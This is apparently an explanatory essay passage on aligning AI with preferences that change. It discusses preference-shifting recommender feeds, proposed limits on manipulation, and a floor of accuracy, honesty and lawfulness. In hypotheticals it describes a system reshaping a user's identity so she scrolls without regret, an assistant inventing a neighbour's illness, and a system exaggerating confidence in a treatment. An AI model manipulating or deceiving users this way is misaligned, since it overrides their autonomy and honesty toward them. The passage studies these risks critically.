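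Ordinary models of reinforcement learning keep the reward function fixed, but Carroll and colleagues (2024) treat a person's reward function as part of the situation, which the system's actions can alter. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) explains that each of the common training methods then favours a different moment. Inverse reinforcement learning relies on the preferences a person showed in early demonstrations, RLHF favours her later judgement, after the interaction, and recommender systems favour immediate engagement. The mathematics does not show which of these moments should count.

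One cautious response is to allow only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing according to every reward function the person might have. This rules out the new feed, which gives Maya 20 instead of 40 by her original tastes. It would also rule out encouraging the woman who doesn't want schooling to go to school, if schooling is worse by her present tastes, even if it is better by the ones she would acquire there. Doing nothing always passes the test, and Kanwal and Tran think that in practice the test would often select it.

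They would accept that AI systems influence people, and limit how. On their account a person has several layers of preference, from momentary wants through practical goals to her sense of who she is and her values. One of their constraints limits the conflict between these layers. If D(t) measures how far they recommend different actions at time t, the system must keep

D(0) + γD(1) + γ²D(2) + …

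below some tolerance, where γ is a number up to 1 that can give later conflicts less weight. If the new feed leaves Maya scrolling every night while she still thinks of herself as a musician, the total may exceed the limit. Another constraint requires that she should not regret the course of events when she looks back on it with her final preferences.

A system could satisfy both by changing Maya's idea of herself along with her tastes, until she scrolled contentedly and without regret. Kanwal and Tran therefore also want to limit manipulation and keep people's beliefs grounded in evidence. These further limits provide most of the protection in such a case, but they depend on a judgement about which influences are acceptable, since a teacher who gives a child a love of music also changes what the child wants.

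There is good evidence that online systems influence people, although it doesn't establish changes this deep. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which altering what people saw shifted the emotions they expressed. In another experiment, people who stopped using Facebook before the 2018 American elections became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. Emotions and political attitudes affect people's preferences about how to live, though they are not the same as those preferences.

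### A floor of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness

Given these difficulties, developers might settle some matters without consulting preferences. Kazeev and Phan propose that an AI system should aim for competence, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, within constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. It should not break these constraints to satisfy any preference, however popular, and should refuse when it can't help without breaking them. Within these constraints, it could adapt to people's languages and customs, and to their different answers to questions such as how much to rely on one's family.

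The constraints are meant to stop well-intentioned deception as well as flattery. Kazeev and Phan point out that a system judged by results would discover that exaggerating confidence in a treatment makes patients more likely to keep taking it. Suppose Maya's assistant could get her to visit her neighbour by saying falsely that the neighbour is ill. If the assistant values the visit at 10 and subtracts 4 for lying, it will lie. If honesty is a constraint, it may not invent the illness however valuable the visit is, though it may still choose what to emphasise, as an honest doctor would.

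Kazeev and Phan argue that the floor differs from ordinary moral opinion because each part has an external test. For example, accuracy is tested against the facts, and honesty against the system's own estimate of what is true. Lawfulness fits this description least well. They define the rule of law as rules applying predictably and to everyone, but a statute can meet that definition and still be unjust. They also cite a report that 67 countries criminalise consensual sex between people of the same sex. An assistant asked to help a couple in one of those countries avoid the police would need to know whether the law deserves its cooperation, which it can't determine from how predictably the law is applied.

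The floor also doesn't settle most of what the assistant should do for Maya that evening. Kazeev and Phan say that the user's goal determines what counts as a competent answer, and that when the goal is in dispute, choosing it is a legitimate matter of values. At nine, an accurate and honest assistant can tell Maya how late she stayed up last night, what she asked for this morning and that her neighbour has no other visitors. If she hears this and asks for her phone again, the assistant needs another standard to decide whether to unlock it.
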